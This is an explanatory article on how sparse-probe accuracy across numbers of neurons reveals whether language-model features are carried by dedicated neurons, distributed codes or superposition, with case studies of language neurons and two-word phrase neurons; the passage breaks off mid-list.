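# Probe accuracy as a function of the number of neurons, and what it reveals about how features are encoded

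## How accuracy is measured against k, and what each kind of code predicts

A sparse probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property of a neural network's input, such as whether a text is in French, from the activity of at most k of its neurons. Interpretability researchers train such probes for a range of values of k and plot the score against k to judge how the network encodes the property. If a probe using one neuron scores nearly as well as one using several hundred, that neuron may encode the property by itself. If the score climbs slowly, each of many neurons probably carries a little of the information. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probes to look for more than 100 properties in seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

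### Neurons, features and probes

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, one list per layer. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a fixed function, called the nonlinearity, to each resulting number separately. The graph of this function is not a straight line. The simplest nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The models in Gurnee and colleagues' study use a smoother function called GELU. A neuron is one entry in the list after the nonlinearity is applied, and its activation is that entry's value. A neuron fires on an input when its activation is well above zero. In image networks, the equivalent of a neuron is one unit or filter.

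Here, a feature is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "this text is French" or "this word is a verb". The field has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind. Only the second is practical for probing, because someone has to label the examples. The third would also assume part of what a probe is meant to find out.

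A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts that the feature is present if the total is above zero. Training fits only the probe's weights, usually by logistic regression, and leaves the network unchanged. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights. Linearity matters because a neuron in the next layer also starts from a weighted sum, so the network could in principle read anything a linear probe can in a single step. Results from a more powerful probe would be harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues give the extreme example of using the whole of GPT-3 as a "probe" on raw word vectors. It could detect almost anything, so we would learn nothing about the vectors from its success. Keeping k small limits the probe's power further.

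Even so, a successful probe supports only a modest claim. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), ranks claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can do better with the activations than without them" up to a full account of the computation, with probe scores near the bottom. A result it reviews, by Hänni and colleagues (2024), shows why. In suitable random, untrained layers, a linear readout can recover every "A and B" combination of the input features to good accuracy, even though nothing downstream uses those combinations.

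### Drawing one curve

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect inputs with and without the feature, label them, and set some aside as a test set.
2. Run the network on all of them and record the activations of every neuron in a layer. For a feature of a whole text, such as its language, average each neuron over the text.
3. Choose k neurons, using the training examples only.
4. Fit a fresh classifier to those k neurons, again on the training examples.
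5. Score it on the test set.
6. Repeat for the next value of k, and for other layers.

The refit in step 4 is necessary because a neuron's best weight depends on which other neurons are in the set, so the weights for a 4-sparse probe can't simply be copied from a 256-sparse probe. The test set matters more as k grows, because a probe with hundreds of weights can fit chance patterns in the training data.

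Step 3 is the hard one because there are too many possible sets of neurons to try them all. The largest model in Gurnee and colleagues' study has 16,384 neurons in each layer, which makes about 134 million possible pairs and some 3 quadrillion sets of four. The quickest method ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations in the two classes and keeps the top k. For their sweeps from k = 256 down to k = 1, Gurnee and colleagues instead fit a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, refit the probe on those, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. For small k, they could also run an exact search on the neurons left after a first filter by difference of averages. The methods do not always pick the same neurons, which can change the curve.

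Published curves often combine many such runs. In the team's comparison of model sizes, each point is the best test score across layers, averaged over a collection of features, so two points on the same curve may come from different layers. Choosing the best layer by test score also inflates the scores somewhat.

### The scores on the vertical axis

Plain accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It misleads when the feature is rare, because a probe that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time about a feature present in 1% of examples. Two other measures avoid this. Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the true cases to which it answers "yes". F1 combines them:

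F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but its baseline depends on how common the feature is. A probe that always predicts "yes" scores 0.67 when half of the examples have the feature and about 0.20 when 11% do. In Gurnee and colleagues' datasets, the share of positive examples ranges from 11% for languages to 50% for a person's gender, so an F1 of 0.7 may be a strong result for a language but barely better than always predicting "yes" for gender.

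Precision and recall are also informative separately. As a detector of French, a neuron that fires only on French nouns has high precision and low recall, because everything it fires on is French but it misses the verbs. A neuron that fires on all Romance languages has low precision and high recall, as does one that fires on French and several unrelated things. The two scores alone cannot distinguish the last two cases.

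The remaining common score, AUC, doesn't depend on a single choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of positives the probe catches (the hit rate) against the share of negatives it wrongly flags (the false-alarm rate) as the threshold moves from high to low. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher probe output than a randomly chosen negative one. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* derives this equality for recordings from the brain. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

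### Dedicated neurons and distributed codes

A dedicated, or monosemantic, neuron fires when one feature is present and hardly ever otherwise, while a polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated features. Both terms describe individual neurons, whereas a distributed code describes how a layer carries a feature. In a distributed code, a combination of neurons carries the feature and no single neuron does so alone. The combination may be as small as three neurons or as large as a tenth of the layer. In a redundant code, several neurons carry the same information, and any one of them would be enough.

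The nonlinearity gives us a reason to expect dedicated neurons. The residual stream of a transformer language model, by contrast, is a list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. If we rotated the whole list and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model would behave exactly the same. As Elhage and colleagues point out for word vectors, such a space has no special axes, so there is no reason to expect a feature to lie along any particular axis.

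The rotation trick fails where a nonlinearity acts on each number separately. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the output now depends on the choice of axes, researchers say the layer has a privileged basis. Two features that share a neuron pass through the same nonlinearity and can distort each other, so training has some incentive to align features with separate neurons, where they can vary independently. Other incentives can outweigh this one, and Elhage and colleagues state that a privileged basis makes it meaningful to ask whether features align with neurons but does not guarantee that they do. In the residual stream, where the trick works, accuracy should rise slowly with the number of coordinates probed, regardless of how the model represents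 features.

### Superposition

Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, is thought to be the main reason features don't align with individual neurons. In a layer of n neurons, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another, so if the layer stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the readout for another changes slightly.

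Elhage and colleagues showed how this arises in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU at the output. When the features were active most of the time, the model gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions along one line. At 90% absence, it stored all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

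A still smaller example, worked out by Shi and colleagues, shows why rarity matters. Two features are each present independently with probability p, and only one number is available to store them. Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p. Alternatively, one feature can add 1 to the number and the other subtract 1, with a ReLU used to read off the positive and negative parts. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2p². Sharing the number therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 5%, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

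The survey warns that a low linear score does not show that a feature is absent. In this example, a linear readout that must reproduce the value of either feature can never explain more than half of its variance, however rare the features are. The warning matters less for the probes behind accuracy curves, because they only have to classify. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 detects the first feature in the example with perfect precision and a recall of 1 − p. A threshold fails on some other arrangements, such as when a feature corresponds to a middling value of a neuron that other features push up or down.

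Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so an accuracy curve for a single feature can't establish it. Such a curve can suggest superposition where there is none, or miss it where it exists.

Accuracy can rise slowly with k even without superposition. If a layer has as many features as neurons, each on its own axis, rotating the code makes every neuron respond to several features and spreads every feature across several neurons. The feature directions stay at right angles, so they don't overlap. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition should be defined by the overlap of feature directions and whether the features can be read back, not by how neurons respond. They also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons appear even though every feature could have had its own neuron. Random starting weights happened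 to put several features on one neuron, and training left them there.

Superposition can also occur without a slow rise in accuracy as k increases. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that encode 200 features, with each neuron firing for one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Because code and romance rarely appear together, the rest of the network can use context to distinguish the two. A probe trained and tested only on Python files would score almost perfectly at k = 1, even though every neuron is polysemantic.

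The team therefore starts its case for superposition in real models with a count. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and, they argue, probably has information about more people than that, even before adding common phrases and other facts. This is plausible, but it is an estimate rather than a measurement, and it covers the whole model without giving a figure for any one layer.

### What simple codes predict

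We can use an idealised model to predict the shape of the accuracy curve that each kind of code should produce. In this model, half of the examples have the feature, and every neuron's activation within each class follows a bell curve (a Gaussian) with a standard deviation of 1. The centres of the two curves lie d apart, so d measures how well one neuron separates the classes, in units of its own noise. This separation is the d′ of signal detection theory, and *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* describes the equal-variance version of the model as perhaps the most common of its kind.

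Now add up k such neurons whose noise is independent. The centres of the two sums lie kd apart. Variances of independent noise add, so the standard deviation of each sum is √k. The separation in units of noise is therefore kd/√k, or √k·d. The best threshold lies midway, half of that distance from either centre, and the share of examples on the correct side of it is

accuracy = Φ(√k·d/2),

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. No cleverer classifier would help in this setting. Das and Geisler (2021), in *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions*, list it among the few cases with a simple exact answer: when two Gaussian classes have the same spread and the same correlations, the optimal boundary is flat, and a flat boundary is what a linear probe has.

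With d = 1, the formula gives an accuracy of 69% at k = 1, 84% at k = 4 and 98% at k = 16. A single neuron with d = 4 gives 98% on its own, and adding neurons that carry no information about the feature does not change the accuracy.

When neurons differ in quality but their noise is still independent, the squares of their separations add up. One neuron with d = 4 contributes 16, as do sixteen neurons with d = 1. A suitable rotation of the layer turns the first case into the second, spreading the dedicated neuron's signal evenly over sixteen neurons without loss. Both layers therefore hold the same information, and both reach 98% by k = 16. Their curves differ at small k because accuracy there depends on how well the feature lines up with the neuron axes. Mixed cases fall in between. For example, the squared separations of one neuron with d = 2 and twelve with d = 1 also add up to 16, and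 the curve starts at 84% and climbs slowly to 98%.

A useful control is to replace the neurons with random weighted mixtures of neurons and measure the accuracy of each mixture on its own. If one neuron in a layer of 1,024 is dedicated to the feature, with d = 4, a typical mixture has a separation of only 4/√1,024, about 0.13, and an accuracy of 52%. If instead all 1,024 neurons have d = 1, a typical mixture separates the classes roughly as well as a typical neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two-word phrases and found that the best single neurons beat the best single mixtures, which is evidence that the neuron axes in those layers align with features better than random directions do.

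Independent noise is a strong assumption. Neurons in one layer read the same input, so whatever makes one of them fire a little too much, a topic or a style of writing, often affects the others as well. Let every pair of neurons have noise correlation ρ. The variance of the sum is then k + k(k − 1)ρ, and the squared separation, which was k·d², becomes

k·d² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As k grows, the squared separation approaches d²/ρ. With d = 1 and ρ = 0.25, this limit is 4, so the separation approaches 2 and accuracy never exceeds 84%.

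| k | One dedicated neuron, d = 4 | Many weak neurons, d = 1, independent noise | Many weak neurons, d = 1, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 78% |
| 16 | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| 64 | 98% | over 99.9% | 84% |
| no limit | 98% | 100% | 84% |

The last column shows that a real curve can level off before the probe has found all the neurons that encode the feature. In this example thousands of neurons may carry the feature equally well, but the curve is nearly flat after the first few dozen because the neurons share noise and the rest repeat the same errors. At ρ = 1 the neurons are exact copies and the curve is flat from the start, so a feature with one dedicated neuron produces the same curve as a feature with fifty identical ones.

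Neuroscientists were the first to encounter the problem that correlated noise can limit the benefit of pooling neurons. *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* used light to stimulate neurons and calculated that higher firing rates alone would raise the ceiling on the pooled signal-to-noise ratio by 10.6%, while higher rates together with weaker correlations would raise it by 20.1%. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, a study of the hippocampus, stresses that correlation imposes a ceiling only if part of the shared noise moves the neurons in the same pattern as the feature would. The simplest case is equal positive correlation among neurons whose activity all rises with the feature.

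When some neurons rise with the feature and others fall, positive correlation helps, because subtracting one group from the other cancels the shared noise. With one neuron of each kind, d = 1 and ρ = 0.25, accuracy is 79%, compared with 76% if the noise is independent and 74% if both neurons rise with the feature. For larger groups, Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2014), in *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, modelled two opposed pools with fewer than a hundred neurons in total and correlations of roughly 0.01 to 0.03, and found that the error rate could fall by many orders of magnitude.

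The same cancellation can lead a probe to use a neuron that carries no information about the feature. When a probe reads one neuron with d = 1 and another with d = 0, and their noise is correlated at ρ = 0.8, it gives the second neuron a negative weight. This subtracts the shared noise and raises accuracy from 69% to 80%. A gain from k = 1 to k = 2 therefore does not prove that two neurons encode the feature.

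The choice of score also partly determines whether the curve seems to jump or rise gradually. In the Gaussian model, AUC equals Φ(D/√2), where D is the total separation. The weak independent neurons that gave accuracies of 69%, 84% and 98% have AUCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.998, so most of the increase in AUC occurs by k = 4. Rare features have the opposite effect on F1, keeping it low even when the neurons separate the classes well. At D = 4, F1 is 0.98 on balanced classes. If only 1% of examples have the feature and the threshold stays the same, false alarms outnumber hits by more than two to one and F1 drops to 0.46, although the neurons are no worse.

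### How many features a layer can store and still let a probe read

Superposition would matter little for probes if crowded features were unreadable by linear means. Theoretical work published in 2026 gives limits on this. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often run together. One is that a layer stores features linearly, as a sum of directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. The other is that a linear probe can read them back. They asked how many neurons n a layer needs for m features if at most s of them are active on any one input, and if every probe must be accurate to within a fixed error on every such input. (The papers write k for the number of active features; it has nothing to do with the size of a sparse probe.)

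If any decoding method is allowed, older results from compressed sensing show that a number of neurons proportional to s·log(m/s) is enough, where s is the number of simultaneously active features and m is the number of stored features. The team proved that s²·log m is enough for linear probes, and that nearly as many, (s²/log s)·log(m/s), are necessary. The number of neurons needed for linear probes therefore grows roughly with the square of s but only with the logarithm of m, so a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons and still leave all of them readable by a linear probe.

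The proof of sufficiency is short. Each feature gets a random direction, with every entry +1/√n or −1/√n. In high dimensions such directions are almost at right angles. If no two overlap by more than ε/s, then s active features can disturb a readout by at most ε, and random directions achieve this once n is of the order of s²·log m/ε². With the constants in the proof, a million features with ten active at a time and an error below one half fit in about 22,000 neurons. A billion features fit in about 33,000, but doubling the number of active features to twenty takes the million-feature layer to about 88,000.

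To prove that the width requirement is necessary, the authors showed that in too narrow a layer, some probe must overlap noticeably with at least 2s other features. At least s of these disturb the probe in the same direction, so an input containing only those s features makes it fail. The authors also extended the argument to features that are either present or absent and to probes that only have to give the right answer on either side of a threshold, as the classifiers behind accuracy curves do. The width requirement in these cases is the same up to constants.

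*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers typical cases rather than inputs designed to defeat a probe. It assumes that directions are random, fixes the set of active features in advance, and allows the readout to fail with some small probability. Interfering contributions then mostly cancel out, and on the order of s·log m neurons are enough. For a million features, ten active at a time, the same error tolerance and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula without outside noise gives about 1,500 neurons, compared with 22,000 for the worst-case construction. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, the failure rate closely matched a Gaussian approximation wherever failures were rare.

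Trained networks probably fit neither setting exactly. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, and then the interference is neither random nor chosen by an adversary. Still, the typical case seems the better guide to test scores, because they are averages over ordinary inputs.

Neither result alone predicts the shape of an accuracy curve. Both concern probes that may use every neuron in the layer, and both are unaffected by rotation, so they hold whether or not a code is aligned with the neuron axes. However, the random construction can be put into the Gaussian formula. In each neuron, the feature contributes one unit of signal, either positive or negative, and ten other active features each contribute one unit with a random sign, which produces noise of about √10. This makes d about 0.32 for every neuron, whatever the width of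 the layer. A sparse probe would need about 10 neurons to reach 69% accuracy, 40 to reach 84% and 160 to reach 98%. For a fully distributed code in superposition, accuracy should therefore rise slowly with k, and more slowly when more features are active together.

### The usual reading as a hypothesis

Researchers tend to read a jump at k = 1 as a sign of a dedicated neuron and a slow rise as a sign of a distributed code, from which they often infer superposition. The Gaussian model shows where this rule comes from, but real activations are not Gaussian. After GELU they cluster near zero with a long tail of large values, so the percentages above indicate the shapes of the curves, not the scores to expect. The rule also assumes that the network represents the labelled feature as a single thing, but accuracy for a composite feature such as "athlete" may rise slowly because each sport has its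 own neuron. The rule is best treated as a hypothesis about trained networks. Researchers have tested it on languages, two-word phrases, kinds of athlete, grammatical categories, false statements and faces, and in most of these cases they could check the neurons without relying on the curve.

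## Natural and programming languages, where one neuron nearly suffices

The language of a text is one of the features most likely to have a dedicated neuron, as Gurnee and colleagues expected before they trained any probes. Knowing that a text is French helps a model predict almost every word in it, so a clean signal may be worth a whole neuron. The signal would also be hard to store in superposition, because evidence that a text is French builds up from many small clues, and a graded signal suffers more than a binary one when another feature shares its neuron. The team called neurons that respond to such features "context neurons" and looked for them in Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on a public text collection called the Pile.

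### French, Go and patents

The team built three datasets. For natural languages, they took 28,084 excerpts in nine languages from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. Each excerpt had at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and began at a random point, so that a document's opening lines would not reveal the speaker's country. For programming languages, they took 5,397 source files from GitHub, also in nine languages, and skipped the first 50 tokens of each, which often contain a licence notice in English. The third dataset had 8,413 excerpts from nine parts of the Pile, including US patents, medical abstracts and emails from the energy company Enron. They averaged every neuron's activation over each text and trained probes to tell one class from the other eight.

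Single neurons identified languages well. One neuron fires on French, another on Go code and a third on patents, and the paper shows 21 more of the same type. The Go neuron, in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model, illustrates what such a neuron might be for. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the neuron fires on it only in Go code. Scores were lowest for HTML and XML, whose files contain a lot of ordinary text.

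The Europarl data is all parliamentary speech, so a neuron that responds only to French speeches would score as well on it as one that responds to French in general. The team acknowledged this weakness.

### What averaging does to the score

Averaging over a text can make a weak neuron look excellent. If a neuron's activation on one token separates French from other languages by only d = 0.2, a probe that reads it on a single token is right 54% of the time. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging over 512 tokens multiplies the separation by √512, or about 23, and accuracy rises to 99%. Pooling k neurons follows the same arithmetic, and shared noise limits the gain in both cases. With a correlation of 0.05 between tokens, accuracy after averaging is only 67%. Tokens in one text share a topic and a style, so the real gain is probably much smaller than it would be with independent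 noise.

Averaging also hides which tokens the neuron responds to. If nouns make up a fifth of French tokens, a 512-token French excerpt has about 102 nouns, give or take 9. The neuron that fires only on French nouns would then have an average clearly above zero in every French excerpt and zero everywhere else, so it would classify texts perfectly while missing 80% of French tokens.

To address this, Gurnee and colleagues recorded how strongly the neurons picked out by the probes activated on every token. The distributions inside and outside the target context were largely separate, so the French neuron is not a noun neuron. They also compared activations on the same token, such as "return", in different contexts.

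### Switching one neuron off

A neuron can detect French even if the rest of the model doesn't use its output. To test whether the model used these neurons, the team ablated them one at a time, fixing each at zero on every token and measuring the change in the model's loss, which is its average penalty for assigning low probability to the actual next token. Loss rose on text in the language the neuron detects and barely changed on other text. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion.

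The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. Other neurons may compensate for the missing one, or only a small part of the larger model's computation may depend on it. Ablating a single neuron cannot distinguish these explanations, but if the neurons are redundant, ablating a group of them together should do far more damage than the sum of the individual ablations.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) saw the redundant pattern for a different task in Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Six of its neurons promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six substantially changed most predictions.

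The closest evidence for languages comes from *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), which ranked neurons by how much of their activity fell on one of four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and code) and zeroed the top 2% for each. Compared with zeroing the same number of random neurons, this raised the loss on the matching text by an average of 1.82 nats in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.19 in a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.37 in a 7-billion-parameter model. These effects are severe, since a rise of one nat cuts the probability of the correct next token to about 37% of its former value, on a geometric average. Loss on the other three kinds of text hardly changed.

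Larger models therefore still depend on their language-selective neurons as a group, so the 0.2% more likely reflects a function shared among many neurons than one the model no longer depends on. This doesn't prove that the neurons are redundant, because 2% of the neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model is about 9,000, and each could perform a different small part of the function. The three models also come from different developers, so the trend with size is only suggestive.

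### Exceptions, and why proof is so hard

The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text and on other tokens strongly associated with France. Many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments, which programmers write in ordinary language. Gurnee and colleagues think these exceptions confirm each neuron's main role, which seems fair, since a comment in a Go file is arguably not Go. But these neurons therefore respond to features slightly different from the labeled ones.

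It also shows why the team said only that the neurons "appear to be genuinely monosemantic". To prove it, someone would have to decide whether quotations, surnames and menus count as French, for example, and then check the neuron against that definition over billions of tokens. Very rare features are the worst problem. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only about 14 times in the whole Europarl dataset, too few to notice in a histogram of 14 million tokens. Features that never occur in parliamentary debate would not appear at all. The team advises inspecting the neuron's strongest activations by hand in text where French is not expected. There is also a theoretical reason to look, since features that hardly ever occur together can share a neuron with almost no interference.

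The rarity of French matters here as it does for F1. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of French tokens and 0.5% of all others. In a balanced set of nine languages, 96% of its firings are on French, but in a general collection with 0.5% French, less than half are.

### A German neuron during training

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich et al., 2023) tracks one context neuron across training checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The probes used individual activations, 10,000 from German text and 10,000 from English, so averaging could not inflate the scores. The best neuron reached an F1 of 0.97, against a baseline of 0.67. The probes only had to distinguish German from English, so a neuron that also fired on Dutch would have scored just as well.

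In total, 229 neurons, nearly 2% of those in the model, detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most became good detectors around the tenth checkpoint and no longer were by the fifteenth, and ablating most of them did not noticeably change the loss. The model therefore briefly had many neurons that could each identify German fairly well but that it barely used. A probe at k = 1 would have scored highly throughout.

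The best neuron survived, and it shows even more clearly that a neuron can detect German accurately before the model relies on it heavily. Its F1 was already 0.9 at the thirteenth copy, which left little room for improvement. Ablating it, here by setting it to its average value on English text instead of zero, raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at the twentieth copy but by more than 10% at the hundredth.

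Quirke and colleagues also found that, in the finished model, the neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens. It also acts through neurons in later layers that detect particular German three-token sequences and supply the continuation, but only if the German neuron is active. On sequences selected for this dependence, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss. Yet the model could already predict these sequences before it came to depend on the neuron, and the dependence did not noticeably improve its predictions. The team guesses that it reduces interference by stopping the sequence detectors from responding to unrelated text.

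### Language neurons in current models

Later work has confirmed that single neurons can detect a language, both in Pythia and in other models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes 30 more context neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Many of these neurons are always active on non-English text. But the idea that one neuron is enough has not held up in larger models.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language of the prompt, and many had an AUC of 1.000 on their own, but the team found no single neuron that controlled the language of the answer. Many of the neurons seem to have narrower roles, such as one for French connectives and conjunctions. The perfect scores are also somewhat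 suspect, because each language had only six prompts, which shared their wording. A neuron that responds to one word of the Italian prompt would score perfectly for Italian. One neuron with a perfect score for Italian is described as "system instruction/configuration text", which has nothing to do with Italian.

This model may still encode language compactly, but in directions that don't align with individual neurons. *LangFIR* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into a few learned features. Removing two of these directions per layer substantially raised the loss in the target language and barely raised it in others. When the target language was English, removing them had almost no effect.

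Several teams have found that selecting neurons by activation alone can fail. A widely used method by Tang and colleagues (2024) selects neurons that are active mostly in one language. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) applied this method to Llama-2-7B, and masking the "Vietnamese" neurons did not lower the model's score on Vietnamese questions (37% before, 38% after). Masking neurons selected by their contribution to the output lowered that score to 22%. It also lowered the English score from 46% to 35%, so these neurons were not exclusively Vietnamese. Armstrong and colleagues did cause large, targeted damage using activation-based selection, but they ranked neurons by how strongly they activated, not by how often their activation was positive, and measured loss on running text instead of exam answers.

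Code shows the same contrast. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) chose neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by combining their activation with their effect on the loss. Zeroing 315 Go neurons cut the share of Go problems that the model solved within three attempts from 35% to 4%, while Python fell only from 46% to 45%. Zeroing 315 random neurons left Go at 33%. The separation is unusually clean for Go, though. Zeroing the C++ neurons cut performance on Java by more than a third, and zeroing the Python neurons cut JavaScript by 78%. The effect on JavaScript was nearly absent in the other model they tested. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) likewise reports language-specific neurons for most programming languages in Llama 3.1 but none for Java or C#, which are close to other languages.

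Natural languages can overlap in the same way. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) studied seven languages and found that 93% of the Chinese-related neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also set apart at least one other language, most often Japanese. Neutralising the neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia by only 0.01, while neutralising the 232 shared by Chinese and Japanese raised it by 1.24. The paper also found neurons that distinguish English by taking negative values. A linear probe can use these neurons because it can set its threshold anywhere, but methods that count only positive activations miss them.

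Some "language" neurons may respond to the writing system rather than the language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares Hindi in its own script with Hindi in Latin letters. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the neurons tied only to the native script multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 7.74, a rise in loss of about 2 nats. Ablating neurons common to both scripts had modest effects. Script can't fully explain the French neuron in Pythia, because eight of the nine Europarl languages use the Latin alphabet, although accented letters may have helped distinguish French.

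Even neurons that respond selectively to code affect other tasks. When Armstrong and colleagues zeroed them, accuracy on mathematical word problems written in English fell by 16 to 24 percentage points. The same study shows that languages are atypical features. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity on one of the four kinds of text. When the team compared four groups of academic subjects instead, none of 939,008 neurons passed that threshold, although a linear probe could identify the subject with more than 85% accuracy. They explain that Chinese and English share few tokens, so training on one has little effect on the other's neurons, whereas questions about biology and physics use mostly the same English words.

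## Two-word phrases, where single neurons score highly without being dedicated

Gurnee and colleagues expected two-word phrases to behave in the opposite way to languages. Many units of meaning span several tokens. "Social security" is two tokens, and neither word alone has the meaning of the pair. Even "Harvard" splits into "Har" and "vard" when no space precedes it. The team adopted an earlier suggestion that a model's first layers combine such tokens into a larger vocabulary of words, names and phrases. This vocabulary could easily have more entries than a layer has neurons, in which case the entries would have to share neurons.

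### Twenty-one phrases

The team started with the thousand most common two-word sequences in part of the Pile. They dropped those in which one word makes the other too easy to guess, then hand-picked 21 that mean something distinct from their parts, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure". For each phrase, they collected 2,000 snippets of 24 tokens that end in the phrase. They added 4,000 that end in its first word followed by a different word (such as "social workers") and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by a different word (such as "national security"). The probes read only the last token of each snippet, so these scores don't depend on averaging over tokens, unlike those for languages.

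The choice of negatives matters because neurons often respond to a word regardless of its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared activations on 407 ambiguous words in nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The same word used in two senses, such as "bank" for a riverside and for a lender, produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. They argue that researchers often count a neuron as polysemantic when it tracks one word. In the phrase experiment, a neuron that simply detects "security" would fire on the 2,000 positives and on 4,000 of the negatives, giving a precision of 33% and an F1 of 0.5.

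Even so, Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons that separated a phrase from its negatives almost perfectly. Each would count as a dedicated neuron under the usual reading of a high score at k = 1.

The team then recorded the same neurons on 300 million tokens of ordinary text and found that they fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases and word fragments. One neuron in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model fires on "prime factors" but also on "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". The two phrases share no words, so Ait Hou and Hwa's explanation doesn't cover them.

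A common shortcut is to read only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Here it would have suggested a third answer, that the neuron detects one piece of German spelling, because 16 of its top 20 examples over 10 billion tokens are the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe".

### How three shared neurons pick out one phrase

A neuron that fires on a hundred phrases can't identify any of them by itself, but several such neurons together can identify a phrase if it is almost the only one they all respond to.

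The team's main example is three neurons in the same layer that all fire on "social security" and mostly don't fire when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on many other inputs, some more strongly than on "social security". Suppose "social security" sets all three neurons to 1, while another phrase sets the first neuron to 2 and the other two to 0. No threshold on the first neuron can select "social security" without also selecting the other phrase. But the three activations sum to 3 for "social security" and 2 for the other phrase, so a threshold of 2.5 on the sum separates them. In the real model, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the team observed.

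A single neuron can respond to a two-word phrase such as "social security". Let x be 1 if the previous token is "social" and y be 1 if the current token is "security", and let each be 0 otherwise. Attention must first bring over the information about the previous token. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) then outputs 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise.

If the neuron also has to respond to "prime factors", it needs inputs for four words, and it will fire on "social factors" and "prime security" as well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes the same problem with names. A neuron that fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan will also fire for Tim Jordan. But if each neuron responds to a different set of phrases, these mistakes seldom coincide, and summing several neurons gives the correct phrase a clearly higher score than the mistaken ones.

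Small networks can learn this arrangement from data. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on logical formulas made of many "A and B" terms. The networks typically computed each term on several neurons, and different terms used overlapping sets of neurons. Accuracy broke down once a formula had more terms than the network could pack in this way.

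The evidence from a full language model is less tidy. Google DeepMind tested a strong version of the idea on athletes whose names are two tokens long. In this version, each neuron combines the two name tokens directly and adds its result to the output, with no intermediate steps. The test went against it in three ways:

- Blocking communication between the layers involved made the model noticeably worse at naming the athlete's sport, so later neurons were building on earlier ones.
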